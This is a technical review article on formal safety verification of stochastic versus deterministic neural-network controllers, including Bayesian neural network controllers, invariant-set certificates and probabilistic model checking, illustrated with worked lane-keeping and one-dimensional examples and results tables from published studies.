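# Random or Deterministic Controllers: Safety Benefits and Verification Costs

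## Kinds of controller randomness, kinds of guarantee, and the argument at issue

A controller is a rule that takes the observed state of a physical system and returns an action, such as how far to turn a steering wheel or how much torque to apply to a joint. Engineers have long derived such rules by hand from equations of motion. Many newer controllers are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by numerical rewards. That field calls a controller a policy. Nobody can tell by inspecting a trained network what it will do in every situation, so where a wrong action could hurt someone, researchers try to prove mathematically that the system will stay out of danger under that controller. These proofs differ considerably depending on whether the controller may act at random.

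### The closed loop

Take a car keeping to its lane. Its state x(t) at time step t consists of its sideways distance from the centre of the lane and the angle between its nose and the road. The action u(t) is the steering angle. A function f, which stands for the mechanics of the car, gives the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

The controller and the car form a closed loop, in which the controller picks a steering angle, the car moves, and the controller picks again based on the car's new position. A single action matters mostly through the states it leads to. For example, a one-degree steering error that is harmless in the middle of the lane may be harmful at the edge.

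A deterministic controller always gives the same action in the same state. A stochastic controller assigns each state a probability distribution over actions and draws an action from it. For example, when a car is half a metre right of centre, the controller might steer three degrees left on average, with a spread of one degree. *Formal Foundations for Controlled Stochastic Activity Networks* (2025) defines a deterministic controller as the special case in which the distribution puts all its weight on one action. The support of a distribution is the set of actions it can produce. If the steering angle follows a bell curve and isn't clipped, the support contains every angle, however extreme.

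In a Bayesian neural network (BNN), the randomness is in the weights, the numbers that determine the network's output. Instead of fixed weights, a BNN has a probability distribution over weights, which starts as a prior guess and which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior using training data. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a network acts as a controller. At each step the computer draws one set of weights from the posterior, and the resulting deterministic network computes the action. The computer could also draw the weights once and keep them for the whole trip, but then a bad draw would last the whole trip. With a new draw at each step, the next draw may correct a single bad action.

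A controller that has a posterior can still act deterministically. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, trained BNNs to steer a simulated car from camera images. Their controller always took the most likely steering angle, so the same image always produced the same action. They used the posterior separately, to measure how many sampled networks came close to that choice. How a controller reduces the distribution to a single action matters a good deal. In their example, the network gives equal probability to passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, and a controller that takes the average drives straight into it.

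*Automatic AI controller that can drive with confidence* (2024) comes closest to the lane-keeping scenario. Its BNN steers a simulated car and hands over to manual control when the spread of its predictions, relative to their mean, stays beyond a threshold for 50 consecutive two-millisecond steps (0.1 seconds). Strictly speaking, a BNN controller samples its weights while in use. Much of the work on "Bayesian" control instead concerns deterministic actions with uncertainty estimates attached.

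### Noise that does not come from the controller

Gusts of wind and patches of ice also make a car's path unpredictable. Models usually represent them as a disturbance w(t), so that the next state is f(x(t), u(t), w(t)). *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) looks for a deterministic policy and puts all the uncertainty into the starting state and the disturbance. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) instead make only the policy random, and the environment responds to each action in exactly one way. Weaving caused by wind may look the same as weaving caused by the controller, but replacing the controller removes only the second kind.

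Training noise also needs to be distinguished from operating noise. A learner has to try new actions to find better ones, so training usually involves random variation. In *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) write the noisy action as μ(x) + ε, where μ is a deterministic controller and ε is a random number with mean zero and bounded variance. The noise can be added to each action separately, or to the parameters of μ once at the start of each run. Either way, the engineer can set the noise to zero when training ends and deploy μ alone. Montenegro and colleagues analyse how this affects learning and describe it as common practice. Operating noise is any randomness that remains in the controller after training, and it is the subject of the dispute.

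### A controller with a seed

Computers seldom supply true randomness, which complicates the definitions. A stochastic controller on a car's computer normally gets its draws from a pseudo-random number generator. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes this as a deterministic process that takes one or more inputs called seeds and outputs a sequence that looks random under specified statistical tests. The steering angle is then μ(x) plus a number that depends only on the seed and a counter of previous draws. The car steers the same way whenever its position, heading, seed and counter are the same, which raises the question of whether the controller is deterministic.

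Whether a controller that draws on a seeded random number generator is deterministic depends on what counts as its state. Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, treated the equivalent question for a random environment. They attached an endless list of random numbers (p₁, p₂, …), fixed in advance, to each state s, and each step uses up the next number on the list. In this enlarged state space, each action has exactly one outcome, but someone who sees only s still observes a process with the same probabilities as the original. Similarly, a controller meets the definition of determinism if its state includes the seed and the counter. Without them, the same position and heading can produce two degrees of steering now and four degrees later, which makes the controller stochastic.

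A safety proof can treat the controller as deterministic or as random. If the engineer fixes the seed and includes the generator in the model, the proof has to cover only one action for each combination of state and counter. But the verification software must then analyze the generator's inner workings, and a good generator has no simple pattern to exploit. The proof also no longer holds if anyone changes the seed. A proof that leaves out the seed must allow for every number the generator might return, so it treats the controller as random.

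A program that generates normally distributed noise by passing 53-bit uniform numbers through the inverse of the distribution function cannot return values beyond roughly 8.2 standard deviations. The steering noise is therefore bounded in the car even though the distribution is unbounded in theory, but the bound is wide enough to allow large steering deviations. Whether the controller counts as random or deterministic depends on how the proof describes the state. Similarly, NIST describes a pseudorandom process as effectively random "as long as the internal action of the process is hidden from observation".

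### What a guarantee can promise

A sure guarantee, the strictest kind, means that no possible run ever enters an unsafe state. Lechner and colleagues define a run, or trajectory, as a sequence that starts in an allowed initial state and at each step uses some action in the support. This definition ignores probabilities, so a steering angle with a one-in-a-billion chance counts as much as the usual one.

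One way to establish a sure guarantee is to compute the reachable set, which is the set of all states the closed loop can enter. The computation begins with the starting states and repeatedly adds every state that one step can lead to under any action in the support. If the set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for as many steps as the computation covers. For unlimited time, it is often easier to guess an invariant set, which is a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside. If the guessed set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and every possible step from a state in the set leads back into it, then the system is safe for all time by induction.

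For the car, the set of states "within half a metre of the centre" is not invariant, because a car 49 centimetres out and pointing outwards crosses the half-metre mark a moment later. An invariant set can include large offsets only when the car is heading back towards the centre. An invariant set is one example of a certificate, a mathematical object whose properties, once checked, prove a safety claim. Other certificates prove claims about probabilities. One example is a supermartingale, a function of the state whose expected value never rises from one step to the next.

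A probabilistic guarantee allows some chance of failure. Bacci and Parker ask whether, from every starting state, the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps is at most a chosen threshold. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) defines the same kind of safety over N steps, where N can be finite or infinite.

Michelmore and colleagues estimate such a probability by simulation. To keep the chance of an error larger than θ to at most γ, they need more than ln(2/γ)/(2θ²) simulated drives, a number they can calculate in advance. An error of at most one percentage point at 99 per cent confidence requires about 26,500 drives. The result holds only for the simulator and for drives of the simulated length. Lechner and colleagues criticise the limit on drive length, and they also argue that a 99.9 per cent guarantee for a car is not enough if millions of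 cars are on the road (one failure per thousand cars is a thousand failures per million).

The third promise concerns an average. The standard framework for it is a constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) states the requirement as E[C] ≤ b, meaning that the expected total cost C of a run, in which later costs may count for less, stays within a budget b. A single run may exceed the budget by any amount if enough others stay under it. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) also considers two stricter versions, both closer to a sure guarantee than to an average. An almost-sure constraint keeps the total cost within budget on every history that can occur,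 and an anytime constraint does so at every step of those histories.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these guarantees can differ. Suppose a stochastic lane-keeping controller makes ten decisions a second, and each decision has an independent one-in-a-million chance of jerking the car over the line for two seconds. The controller makes 6,000 decisions in a ten-minute trip.

| Requirement | Value for this controller | Met? |
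|---|---|---|
| No run ever leaves the lane | Some runs do | No |
| At most a 1% chance of leaving the lane in one trip | About 0.6% | Yes |
| At most a 1% chance of ever leaving the lane | 100% in the limit, and already about 97% after 100 hours of driving | No |
| At most 0.05 seconds outside the lane per trip, on average | About 0.012 seconds | Yes |

The last requirement still holds if the car spends two seconds over the line on an unlucky trip, forty times the average budget. A sure guarantee does not imply all the others. For example, a deterministic controller that always drives 60 centimetres off centre may never leave the lane, but it fails a budget that limits the average distance from the centre to 20 centimetres.

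### The argument for deterministic controllers

Several researchers say they would rather not deploy random controllers. Montenegro and colleagues (2024) call stochastic controllers "often undesirable from a practical perspective" because they lack robustness, safety and traceability, and name autonomous driving, industrial plants and robots as fields where they fall short. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, describe random actions as often prohibitive in safety-critical domains. McMahan asks the reader to imagine a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes or runs out of fuel.

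These remarks appear in introductions to motivate new algorithms, and none of the three papers sets out to test them. McMahan's example also combines two separate complaints. The random lane change comes from a stochastic policy, but the empty tank comes from a constraint that holds only on average, so a deterministic policy under the same constraint could also leave the tank empty.

Bacci and Parker list several benefits of randomness. A probabilistic policy can balance exploring against exploiting what it has learned, cope with a partly hidden state, serve several objectives at once, help in learning continuous actions, deal with adversaries and break symmetries between identical agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that stochastic policies remain central in "safety-sensitive exploration" because they represent uncertainty and allow controlled sampling. Some of these benefits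 concern training and would remain if the noise were switched off afterwards, but others, such as dealing with an adversary, concern the controller in use.

The case for determinism is stronger as an explicit argument than as a stated preference. It has three premises.

1. Operating noise either enlarges the set of behaviours that a safety proof must cover or lowers the probability of safety that the proof can certify.
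2. Every safety benefit that people claim for operating noise is available without it.
3. No worthwhile guarantee depends on the controller being random.

The conclusion is that, where a task requires a formal guarantee, engineers should prefer a deterministic controller.

If all three premises hold, noise has a drawback and no benefit, so there is no trade-off to consider. If premise 1 holds but premise 2 fails for some benefit, engineers have to compare that benefit with the loss in the proof, and the answer may differ between applications. Premise 3 is needed because some guarantees depend on randomness. For example, a patrol that must be hard to predict cannot be guaranteed unpredictable if it follows a timetable that its opponent has read. A seeded generator does not solve this problem, because anyone who knows the seed can predict its output.

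Premise 1 looks the safest of the three, but its first half assumes that there is a sure guarantee for operating noise to destroy. If gusts of wind can push the car out of its lane whatever the controller does, there is no such guarantee, and the premise depends entirely on its second half, the loss of certified probability.

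## What random actions cost a sure guarantee

Only the first half of premise 1 applies to a sure guarantee, because such a guarantee has no probability for noise to lower. How much harder the larger set of behaviours makes the guarantee to meet depends on the system's safety margin and, for a Bayesian network, on how many of its weights are random.

### Why the probabilities drop out

Let S(x) be the support of the controller's action distribution in state x. A run may use any action in S(x(t)) at each step, so an adversary who knows the system perfectly and may pick any of these actions can produce exactly the same runs as the controller. One can reach an unsafe state if and only if the other can. A sure guarantee for a stochastic controller is therefore a guarantee against this adversary. The proof depends only on which actions are in the support, so making a dangerous action rarer doesn't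 help unless it leaves the support.

If the adversary can reach an unsafe state, so can some deterministic controller that picks its actions from S(x). The shortest run that ends in an unsafe state visits no state twice, because cutting out the loop between two visits would leave a shorter run with the same ending. A deterministic controller can therefore copy this run by using, in each state, the one action that the run uses there. So a stochastic controller has a sure guarantee exactly when every deterministic controller within its support has one.

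When a sure guarantee fails, there is normally a real chance of reaching the unsafe region, though it may be tiny. The specific actions that lead there may each have probability zero despite belonging to the support, as any single exact value of a bell curve does. But suppose the adversary can reach the interior of the unsafe region, and small changes in state and action cause only small changes in the next state and in the controller's distribution. Then all sufficiently similar sequences of actions also reach the unsafe region, and together they have a positive probability.

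### An example with one number

Take a system whose state is a single number x, with every state beyond 1 or below −1 unsafe:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

Without control, any deviation from zero grows by 20 per cent per step. The controller is u = −0.7x + e, where e is the noise, so the closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + e(t). Without noise, the deviation halves at every step.

Suppose e can take any value between −0.3 and 0.3 and the system starts at 0. The adversary does best by always pushing in the same direction. The largest deviation r then follows r(t+1) = 0.5r(t) + 0.3, which gives 0.3, 0.45, 0.525, 0.5625, approaching 0.6 without reaching it. Without noise, the controller would keep the system at 0. The noise widens the reachable set from that single point to almost the whole interval from −0.6 to 0.6, but the system is still surely safe.

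If the noise can be as large as b in either direction, the deviation can approach 2b. The interval [−1, 1] is invariant exactly when b is at most 0.5, because the worst step from the edge leads to 0.5 + b. At b = 0.51 the guarantee fails. If the state starts at 0 and an adversary pushes it at full strength in one direction, it crosses the boundary on the sixth step. Six such pushes in a row are very unlikely if e is uniformly distributed, but a sure guarantee must hold for every possible noise sequence.

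The limit of 0.5 depends on the controller's gain and has to cover wind as well as noise. With a general gain k, so that u = −kx + e, the largest permissible noise without wind is 1 − |1.2 − k|. A weak controller with k = 0.3 allows noise of only 0.1, while k = 1.2 cancels the deviation completely and allows noise of 1. If gusts can add up to 0.3 in either direction at each step, the controller with k = 0.7 allows noise of only 0.2. If gusts can exceed 1, no controller has a sure guarantee, even with the noise switched off.

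Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no margin can fully contain it. Suppose e is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2. The state is then also Gaussian, with a standard deviation of at most 0.2/√0.75, or about 0.231, so the chance of being outside [−1, 1] at a given step is at most about 1.5 in 100,000. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of ever being outside is therefore at most 1.5 per cent. But the state is certain to leave the interval eventually. The chance of leaving on the next step is lowest at x = 0, where it is about 5.7 in 10 million. The chance of surviving n steps is therefore at most (1 − 5.7 × 10⁻⁷)ⁿ, which tends to zero. Together, the two bounds show that exit becomes more likely than not somewhere between about 33,000 and 1.2 million steps.

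The limits of computer arithmetic don't make this controller surely safe, because a generator that stops at 8.2 standard deviations can still return noise of 1.64. If the program instead redraws e whenever its size exceeds 0.5, or 2.5 standard deviations, it discards about 1.2 per cent of its draws and the system is surely safe for all time. The sure guarantee takes little extra work with one random number per step, but much more with a hundred random weights.

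### Replacing the random choice with a fixed one

A proof that a stochastic controller is surely safe also covers any deterministic controller μ with μ(x) in S(x) for every state x, because each run of μ is also a run of the stochastic controller. The same invariant set certifies μ with no further checking. In the example, a proof for noise of up to 0.3 covers the controller that always uses e = 0 and the one that always uses e = 0.3.

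The implication doesn't hold in reverse, since the Gaussian version of the example has no sure guarantee even though its noiseless counterpart stays at 0 forever. Fixing the choice can preserve or improve a guarantee of sure safety but can't weaken it. The safety proof doesn't address how well the fixed controller performs its task.

Engineers often remove the noise from a trained controller by using its average action, which may lie outside the support of its action distribution. Suppose a post stands in the middle of the safe interval, making states within 0.1 of zero unsafe too. A controller tosses a coin to choose between u = −1.2x + 0.5 for heads and u = −1.2x − 0.5 for tails. Starting from 0.5, the system only ever visits 0.5 and −0.5, so it is surely safe. The average action, u = −1.2x, takes the system straight to 0 and into the post, although always choosing heads or always choosing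 tails would have been safe. This is a one-dimensional version of the earlier left-or-right obstacle example.

Using the average action is harmless when the next state depends linearly on the action and the invariant set is convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its members. The average action then leads to the average of the possible next states, which also lies in the invariant set. Without the post, the example satisfies both conditions. If either condition fails, the most likely action is a safer choice because it always belongs to the support.

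### Why Bayesian controllers are unsafe by default

A BNN controller with a Gaussian posterior has the same problem as the controller with Gaussian noise. A bias is a constant that a network adds to a neuron's input, and a Gaussian bias on the output neuron alone makes every output possible. Lechner and colleagues conclude that BNNs are usually "unsafe by default". Their 2021 paper appears to be the first to prove safety over unlimited time for BNN controllers. Earlier work had produced statistical guarantees over limited periods.

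Limiting the motor doesn't remove the problem, as one of their test systems shows. It has two state variables:

y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.2u(t)

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.3y(t+1) + 0.05u(t)

The system limits u to between −1 and 1, and a state is unsafe when either variable reaches 1.2 in absolute value. Starting from the origin, holding u at the same limit for six steps is enough to reach an unsafe state. A BNN with unrestricted weights can produce those six actions however well it is trained. Once the support contains every action the system can carry out, the sure guarantee depends only on the system, not on the controller.

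Lechner and colleagues therefore restrict the weights to a box centred on the posterior mean, in which every weight lies within ε of its own mean. If the computer draws a weight vector outside the box, it discards the vector and draws again, which is the many-weight version of redrawing e. They then look for the largest ε for which they can prove that every run is safe as long as all weights come from the box.

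The proof uses an invariant set that the system cannot leave under any weight vector in the box. Because this holds for every vector at every step, the weights may change arbitrarily between steps. The proof therefore also covers the special case of a controller that draws its weights once and keeps them for the whole trip.

Checking each network in the box separately would not be enough for a controller that redraws its network as it runs. Suppose the state is a pair (a, b), one network takes it to (2b, 0), and another takes it to (0, 2a). Either network alone brings every state to (0, 0) within two steps. But if the controller happens to alternate between them, (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), doubling in size at every step.

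The box also contains the mean weights at its centre, so a certificate for the random controller also covers the deterministic network that uses them. Averaging the actions of many sampled networks is riskier. When the action is a single continuous number, the average is still safe, because the network's output varies continuously over the box and so some weights in the box produce that average. But in the collision-avoidance task that Lechner and colleagues also tested, the permitted moves are −1, 0 and 1, and averaging −1 and 1 gives 0, which means staying in the intruder's path.

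### Finding the invariant set

An invariant set for a neural network controller is hard to guess by hand, so Lechner and colleagues train a second, deterministic network g to propose one. The candidate set is all states x with g(x) ≥ 0. A learner trains g to be positive on sampled starting states and negative on sampled unsafe states. A verifier then searches for a counterexample: a starting state outside the candidate set, an unsafe state inside it, or a state inside it that some weight vector in the box leads out of the set. The learner adds each counterexample to the training data and retrains g. If a state x inside the candidate set leads to a state x′ outside it, training can fix this by dropping x from the set or adding x′. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, and the guarantee depends only on that proof.

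The verifier has to treat both the weights and the values of the neurons as unknowns, and the network multiplies them together. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, give these products as the reason why exact methods for ordinary networks don't carry over directly. When the weights lie in a box, two linear inequalities can replace each product without any loss of accuracy. A hidden neuron of the common ReLU type outputs a value h that is never negative, so if its outgoing weight lies between m − ε and m + ε, the product can take any value from (m − ε)h to (m + ε)h and no others. Inputs to the network may be negative, so Lechner and colleagues first split each input into a positive and a negative part. They then pass the constraints to a standard optimisation program.

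The experiments cover three tasks: controlling the two-variable linear system, controlling an inverted pendulum with its physics approximated by straight-line segments, and avoiding an oncoming intruder. Every controller has one hidden layer of 16 neurons. For each task, Lechner and colleagues trained two BNNs, one with random weights from the second layer on and one with all weights random. They measured the half-width ε of the box in multiples of σ, the standard deviation of a weight. With random weights from the second layer on, they certified boxes with ε = 2σ in all three tasks. With all weights random, they certified 0.5σ for the linear system and 1.5σ for the other two tasks.

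The gap is wider in absolute terms. According to the code's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, σ is 0.1 in the networks with random weights only in the second layer and 0.05 in the others. The certified half-widths are therefore 0.2 in the second-layer-only networks and 0.025 or 0.075 in the others.

These widths depend on the quality of the search as well as the safety of the controller. The best results came from a version that first trained the learner on random states, labelled by whether simulated runs from them ended badly. It took between 40 and 877 seconds per controller. Without this initial training, the pendulum controller with all weights random reached only 0.2σ instead of 1.5σ, after 1,729 seconds, and the search failed for both collision-avoidance controllers. Without retraining on counterexamples, only one of six controllers received any certificate. The algorithm also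 returns "unsafe" when it runs out of time, so the true safe boxes may be larger than the certified ones. Lechner and colleagues report no run with ε = 0, so we can't tell from their results how much faster the same search would be for a deterministic network.

### How much of the posterior survives

With a half-width of 2σ, each Gaussian weight falls inside the box with probability 0.954, but all the weights have to do so at once. If they are independent, 100 weights all fall inside with probability 0.954¹⁰⁰, which is less than 1 per cent. The table applies this calculation to the six controllers of Lechner and colleagues, using their layer sizes and counting biases as weights. The last column gives the standard deviation of a single weight after the restriction, as a percentage of its original value.

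| Controller | Random weights | Certified half-width | Share of posterior in the box | Spread left per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, second layer | 17 | 2σ | 45% | 88% |
| Pendulum, second layer | 17 | 2σ | 45% | 88% |
| Collision avoidance, second layer | 51 | 2σ | 9% | 88% |
| Linear system, all layers | 65 | 0.5σ | about 8 × 10⁻²⁸ | 28% |
| Pendulum, all layers | 65 | 1.5σ | about 0.009% | 74% |
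| Collision avoidance, all layers | 115 | 1.5σ | about 0.000007% | 74% |

For the linear system with all weights random, drawing whole weight vectors until one falls inside the box would in effect take forever. If the weights are independent, a computer can instead redraw each weight separately until it falls within its own interval. This produces exactly the same distribution and takes fewer than three attempts per weight on average.

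The small shares don't clearly show how much the controller's behaviour changes. In a network with many weights, almost every draw has at least one weight beyond 2σ, and pulling that weight back may hardly change the action. By the more favourable measure in the last column, a 2σ box preserves most of the randomness. A 0.5σ box preserves little by either measure. In every case, the certified controller samples from a trimmed version of the posterior that Bayes' rule derived from the data, and where it is trimmed depends on what the verifier could prove.

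The box has to be narrow because a sure guarantee must cover even very unlikely combinations of weights. Suppose all 16 hidden neurons output 1 and only the second-layer weights are random. In the worst case within a 2σ box, all 16 weights and the bias deviate by 2σ in the same direction, and the output shifts by 34σ. Independent deviations mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the shift is only √17 σ, or about 4.1σ. The proof therefore has to allow for a shift of about eight standard deviations. With 1,000 hidden neurons under the same assumptions, it would have to allow for about 63. A sure guarantee doesn't take probabilities into account, as the support argument shows, and this makes it more restrictive in larger networks, where the worst case is further from anything the controller is likely to do.

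Part of the loss comes from the shape of the box. Batten and colleagues illustrate their method with a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight, sets negative results to zero, then repeats both steps with a second weight. Both weights are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the input is 1, and an output of at most 1 is safe. The output exceeds 1 only if both weights are positive and their product is greater than 1, which happens about 5 per cent of the time, so about 95 per cent of the posterior is safe. Yet the largest safe box with equal sides centred on the mean has a half-width of 1 and holds only 47 per cent of the posterior. Lechner and colleagues themselves call the box a somewhat restrictive shape and suggest more general ones as future work. Other shapes would recover some of the lost posterior, but they may also bring back the products of unknowns that the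 box made easy to handle.

### Larger networks

Batten and colleagues state that the 2021 method works only for small networks. Their own algorithms draw a weight vector, build a small box around it and expand the box as long as a fast approximate check can still prove it safe. The union of many such boxes covers more of the safe weights than a union of fixed-size boxes, and fixed-size boxes can yield minuscule bounds in high dimensions. On image classifiers, this improved the certified probability by up to 40 per cent. But a classifier produces a single answer, while a controller in a closed loop acts repeatedly and could draw its weights from different boxes at different steps. Every box in the union would have to lead back into the same invariant set for any such mixture of boxes.

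*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also gives a way to prove that weights are unsafe, which the 2021 method lacks. The method searches for a single input at which every network in a box of weights gives an unsafe output. It too works on a network in isolation. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) treats a closed loop, but its BNN is a learned model of the physical system, not the controller, and the result is a probability.

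The most direct successor is *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers*, which also computes a set of weights that is safe for unlimited time. Its method has two phases, and the first constructs a reference set of safe control actions. This line of work seems to have slowed since then. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, still presents the 2021 approach, with its invariant set and its rejection of unsafe weights, as the way to make a BNN controller safe. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares a wide range of verification tools, none of which certifies a controller with random weights. There is no clear published evidence that anyone has certified a large BNN controller in this way.

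Marzari and colleagues describe scalability as the dominant bottleneck for closed-loop proofs in general, including those for deterministic networks, so randomness is only partly to blame for these limits. Still, proofs for deterministic controllers have reached larger networks. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022) trains and verifies deterministic controllers with two hidden layers of 128 neurons each. On a two-variable task with one action, that means about 17,000 weights, compared with 65 in the linear and pendulum tasks of 2021. The verification effort grows only in proportion to the size of the controller. The comparison isn't a fair test of determinism, though, because the 2022 paper proves that the system settles down with probability 1 despite random disturbances, which is weaker than a guarantee about every possible run.

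In the talk *Closed-loop Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks and Stochastic Control Systems*, Lechner sorted the field by whether the controller and the system are random, and marked the case in which both are random as future work. For a sure guarantee with bounded disturbances, the support argument implies that a proof of this case would have to cover the worst combination of disturbance and network weights, because both use up the same safety margin.

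## What random actions cost a probabilistic guarantee

A probabilistic guarantee accounts for how likely each action is, so making a dangerous action rarer improves the guarantee. According to the second half of premise 1, operating noise still lowers the probability of safety that a proof can certify. It can do so by making failure more likely. It can also make the probability of failure harder to compute, so that the proof attempt runs out of time or yields only a pessimistic bound.

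### A branch for every possible action

Probabilistic model checking is a way of computing such probabilities for systems with finitely many states and actions. The engineer supplies a Markov decision process, which lists the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′. A controller that picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s) turns this into a Markov chain, in which each state has a single distribution over next states:

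P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′)

For example, if the controller chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "up" leads to s′ with probability 0.2, this action adds 0.06 to the sum. A program called a model checker then computes the probability that the chain ever reaches an unsafe state.

The program builds the chain outwards from the starting state. It follows one action from each state if the controller is deterministic, but if the controller is stochastic, it must follow every action with a positive probability, including actions that lead to states the deterministic controller would never visit. Neural network controllers usually end in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. No softmax probability is exactly zero, so every available action adds a branch.

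Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, measured how much work these branches add to checking in three simple games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road; in Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall; and in Avoidance, an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid. They trained one controller per game and checked it twice, once as if it always took its most likely action and once choosing actions at random from its full distribution. They also checked each game without a controller, which gives the highest probability of the event under any choice of actions.

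| Event | Most likely action | Full distribution | No controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the far side | 123 states, 2.5 s, probability 0.7 | 496 states, 11 s, probability 0.7 | 496 states, 0.06 s, probability 1.0 |
| Freeway: turns back to the start | 21 states, 0.5 s, probability 1.0 | 272 states, 6 s, probability 1.0 | 272 states, 0.07 s, probability 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 8,192 states, 146 s, probability 0.0 | 40,960 states, 1,313 s, probability 1.0 | 40,960 states, 0.4 s, probability 1.0 |
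| Avoidance: collides in under 100 steps | 625 states, 1.5 s, probability 0.84 | 15,625 states, 1,325 s, probability 0.84 | 15,625 states, 2.0 s, probability 1.0 |

In every row, the stochastic controller reaches as many states as the game allows with no controller. The extra work is greatest in Avoidance, where the full distribution multiplies the number of states by 25, the number of transitions by about 100 and the time by almost 900. The increase from 625 to 15,625 states may come from the agent's movement, since 625 is 25², which would fit two obstacles moving among 25 cells while the agent stays in one, and 15,625 is 25³, which would fit all three moving.

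Much of the extra time may be avoidable. Gross and Spieker report that checking takes negligible time, so nearly all of the extra time goes into building the chain. The model checker takes only 2.0 seconds to build and check all of Avoidance without a controller. A single query to the network returns the probabilities of all actions, so the number of queries need only grow with the number of states. Gross and Spieker expect that a better building process would help.

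### What the collision probabilities show

The largest difference in probability is in Crazy Climber, where the same network never collides if it takes its most likely action and always collides eventually if it acts at random. In a finite chain, a collision probability of zero means that no run collides, so the network has a sure guarantee when it takes its most likely actions. Acting at random removes this guarantee, as the support argument predicts. This result supports the first half of premise 1 more than the second.

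The jump to 1.0 also depends on the unlimited horizon, over which a collision can become certain even if it is very unlikely at each step, as in the lane-keeping example. Late in training, the Crazy Climber controller climbed about 76 levels per run on average, so it was not colliding constantly. A probability over a fixed number of steps, like the one for Avoidance, would have shown how much the noise matters in practice.

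In Freeway and Avoidance, the noise does not change the probability at the one or two decimals reported. Avoidance therefore has the largest increase in work but no measured loss of safety. Both controllers collide 84 per cent of the time there, so neither is safe.

The comparison covers three discrete games with one training run each. The deterministic controllers also came from stochastic training, so the results don't show how safe a controller trained to be deterministic would have been. Checking only a random controller's most likely actions is no substitute for checking the controller itself. Gross and Spieker note that COOL-MC, an earlier tool that connects trained policies to a model checker, handled stochastic policies by checking only their most likely actions. In Crazy Climber, it would have reported a collision probability of zero for a controller that is certain to collide.

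Always taking the most likely action isn't necessarily the safest way to make a random controller deterministic. Suppose a controller at the kerb waits with probability 0.6 and crosses with probability 0.4 at each step. It is certain to cross eventually, but a controller that always takes the more likely action waits forever. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) relies on the standard result that, for path properties of this kind, some deterministic policy without memory attains the best possible probability. The result still holds if we first delete every action that the stochastic controller has zero probability of taking. So when time is unlimited, some deterministic controller that uses only the remaining actions is at least as safe as the stochastic one, but finding it takes further computation.

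### Groups of states and intervals of probability

A pendulum's angle can take infinitely many values, so a program can't check its states one by one. Bacci and Parker therefore cover the state space with a finite number of groups, each a rectangle, an octagon or another flat-sided shape. Their software finds the highest and lowest score that the network gives each action within each group. It converts these scores into an interval that contains the action's probability in every state of the group. It also finds a group that contains every state the action can lead to.

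Repeating this for k steps produces a finite model called an interval Markov decision process, which has intervals in place of probabilities. The software then computes the highest failure probability possible for any values within those intervals. Bacci and Parker prove that the true failure probability from any state in the starting group can't exceed this number.

Wide intervals can make the bound useless. Suppose a car accelerates dangerously with probability 0.01 at each of seven steps, so its true failure probability is about 7 per cent. If the groups are so large that the interval for this action runs from 0 to 0.5, the worst case is 0.5 at every step, and the bound is 99 per cent. With an upper limit of 0.1, the bound is still 52 per cent. Both bounds are valid, but they mostly reflect the size of the groups.

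The remedy is to split the groups. Whenever the interval for some action is wider than a threshold φ, the software samples 1,000 states from the group, measures how the probability varies among them and splits the group at the point that best separates high probabilities from low ones. It repeats this until every interval is narrower than φ. A smaller φ gives a better bound but produces more groups and takes longer.

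The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. In adaptive cruise control, where the car must not hit the one ahead, the bound for the same controller over the same seven steps was 0.62 using rectangles with φ = 0.5 and 0.031 using octagons with φ = 0.33. The tighter bound took 152 minutes to compute instead of 29, partly because the software no longer merged groups that lay inside earlier ones. So at least 0.59 of the looser bound came from imprecision in the proof. For an inverted pendulum, the bound over six steps was 0.057 and took about 70 minutes. These were typically the longest horizons the method could handle within three hours.

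The third task was to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. For the larger set of starting states, rectangles gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the failure probability, but octagons showed that it was 0. Since a softmax gives every action a positive probability, a failure probability of exactly 0 means that no sequence of actions can fail within 20 steps. Any controller choosing from the same actions would therefore have succeeded over this short horizon.

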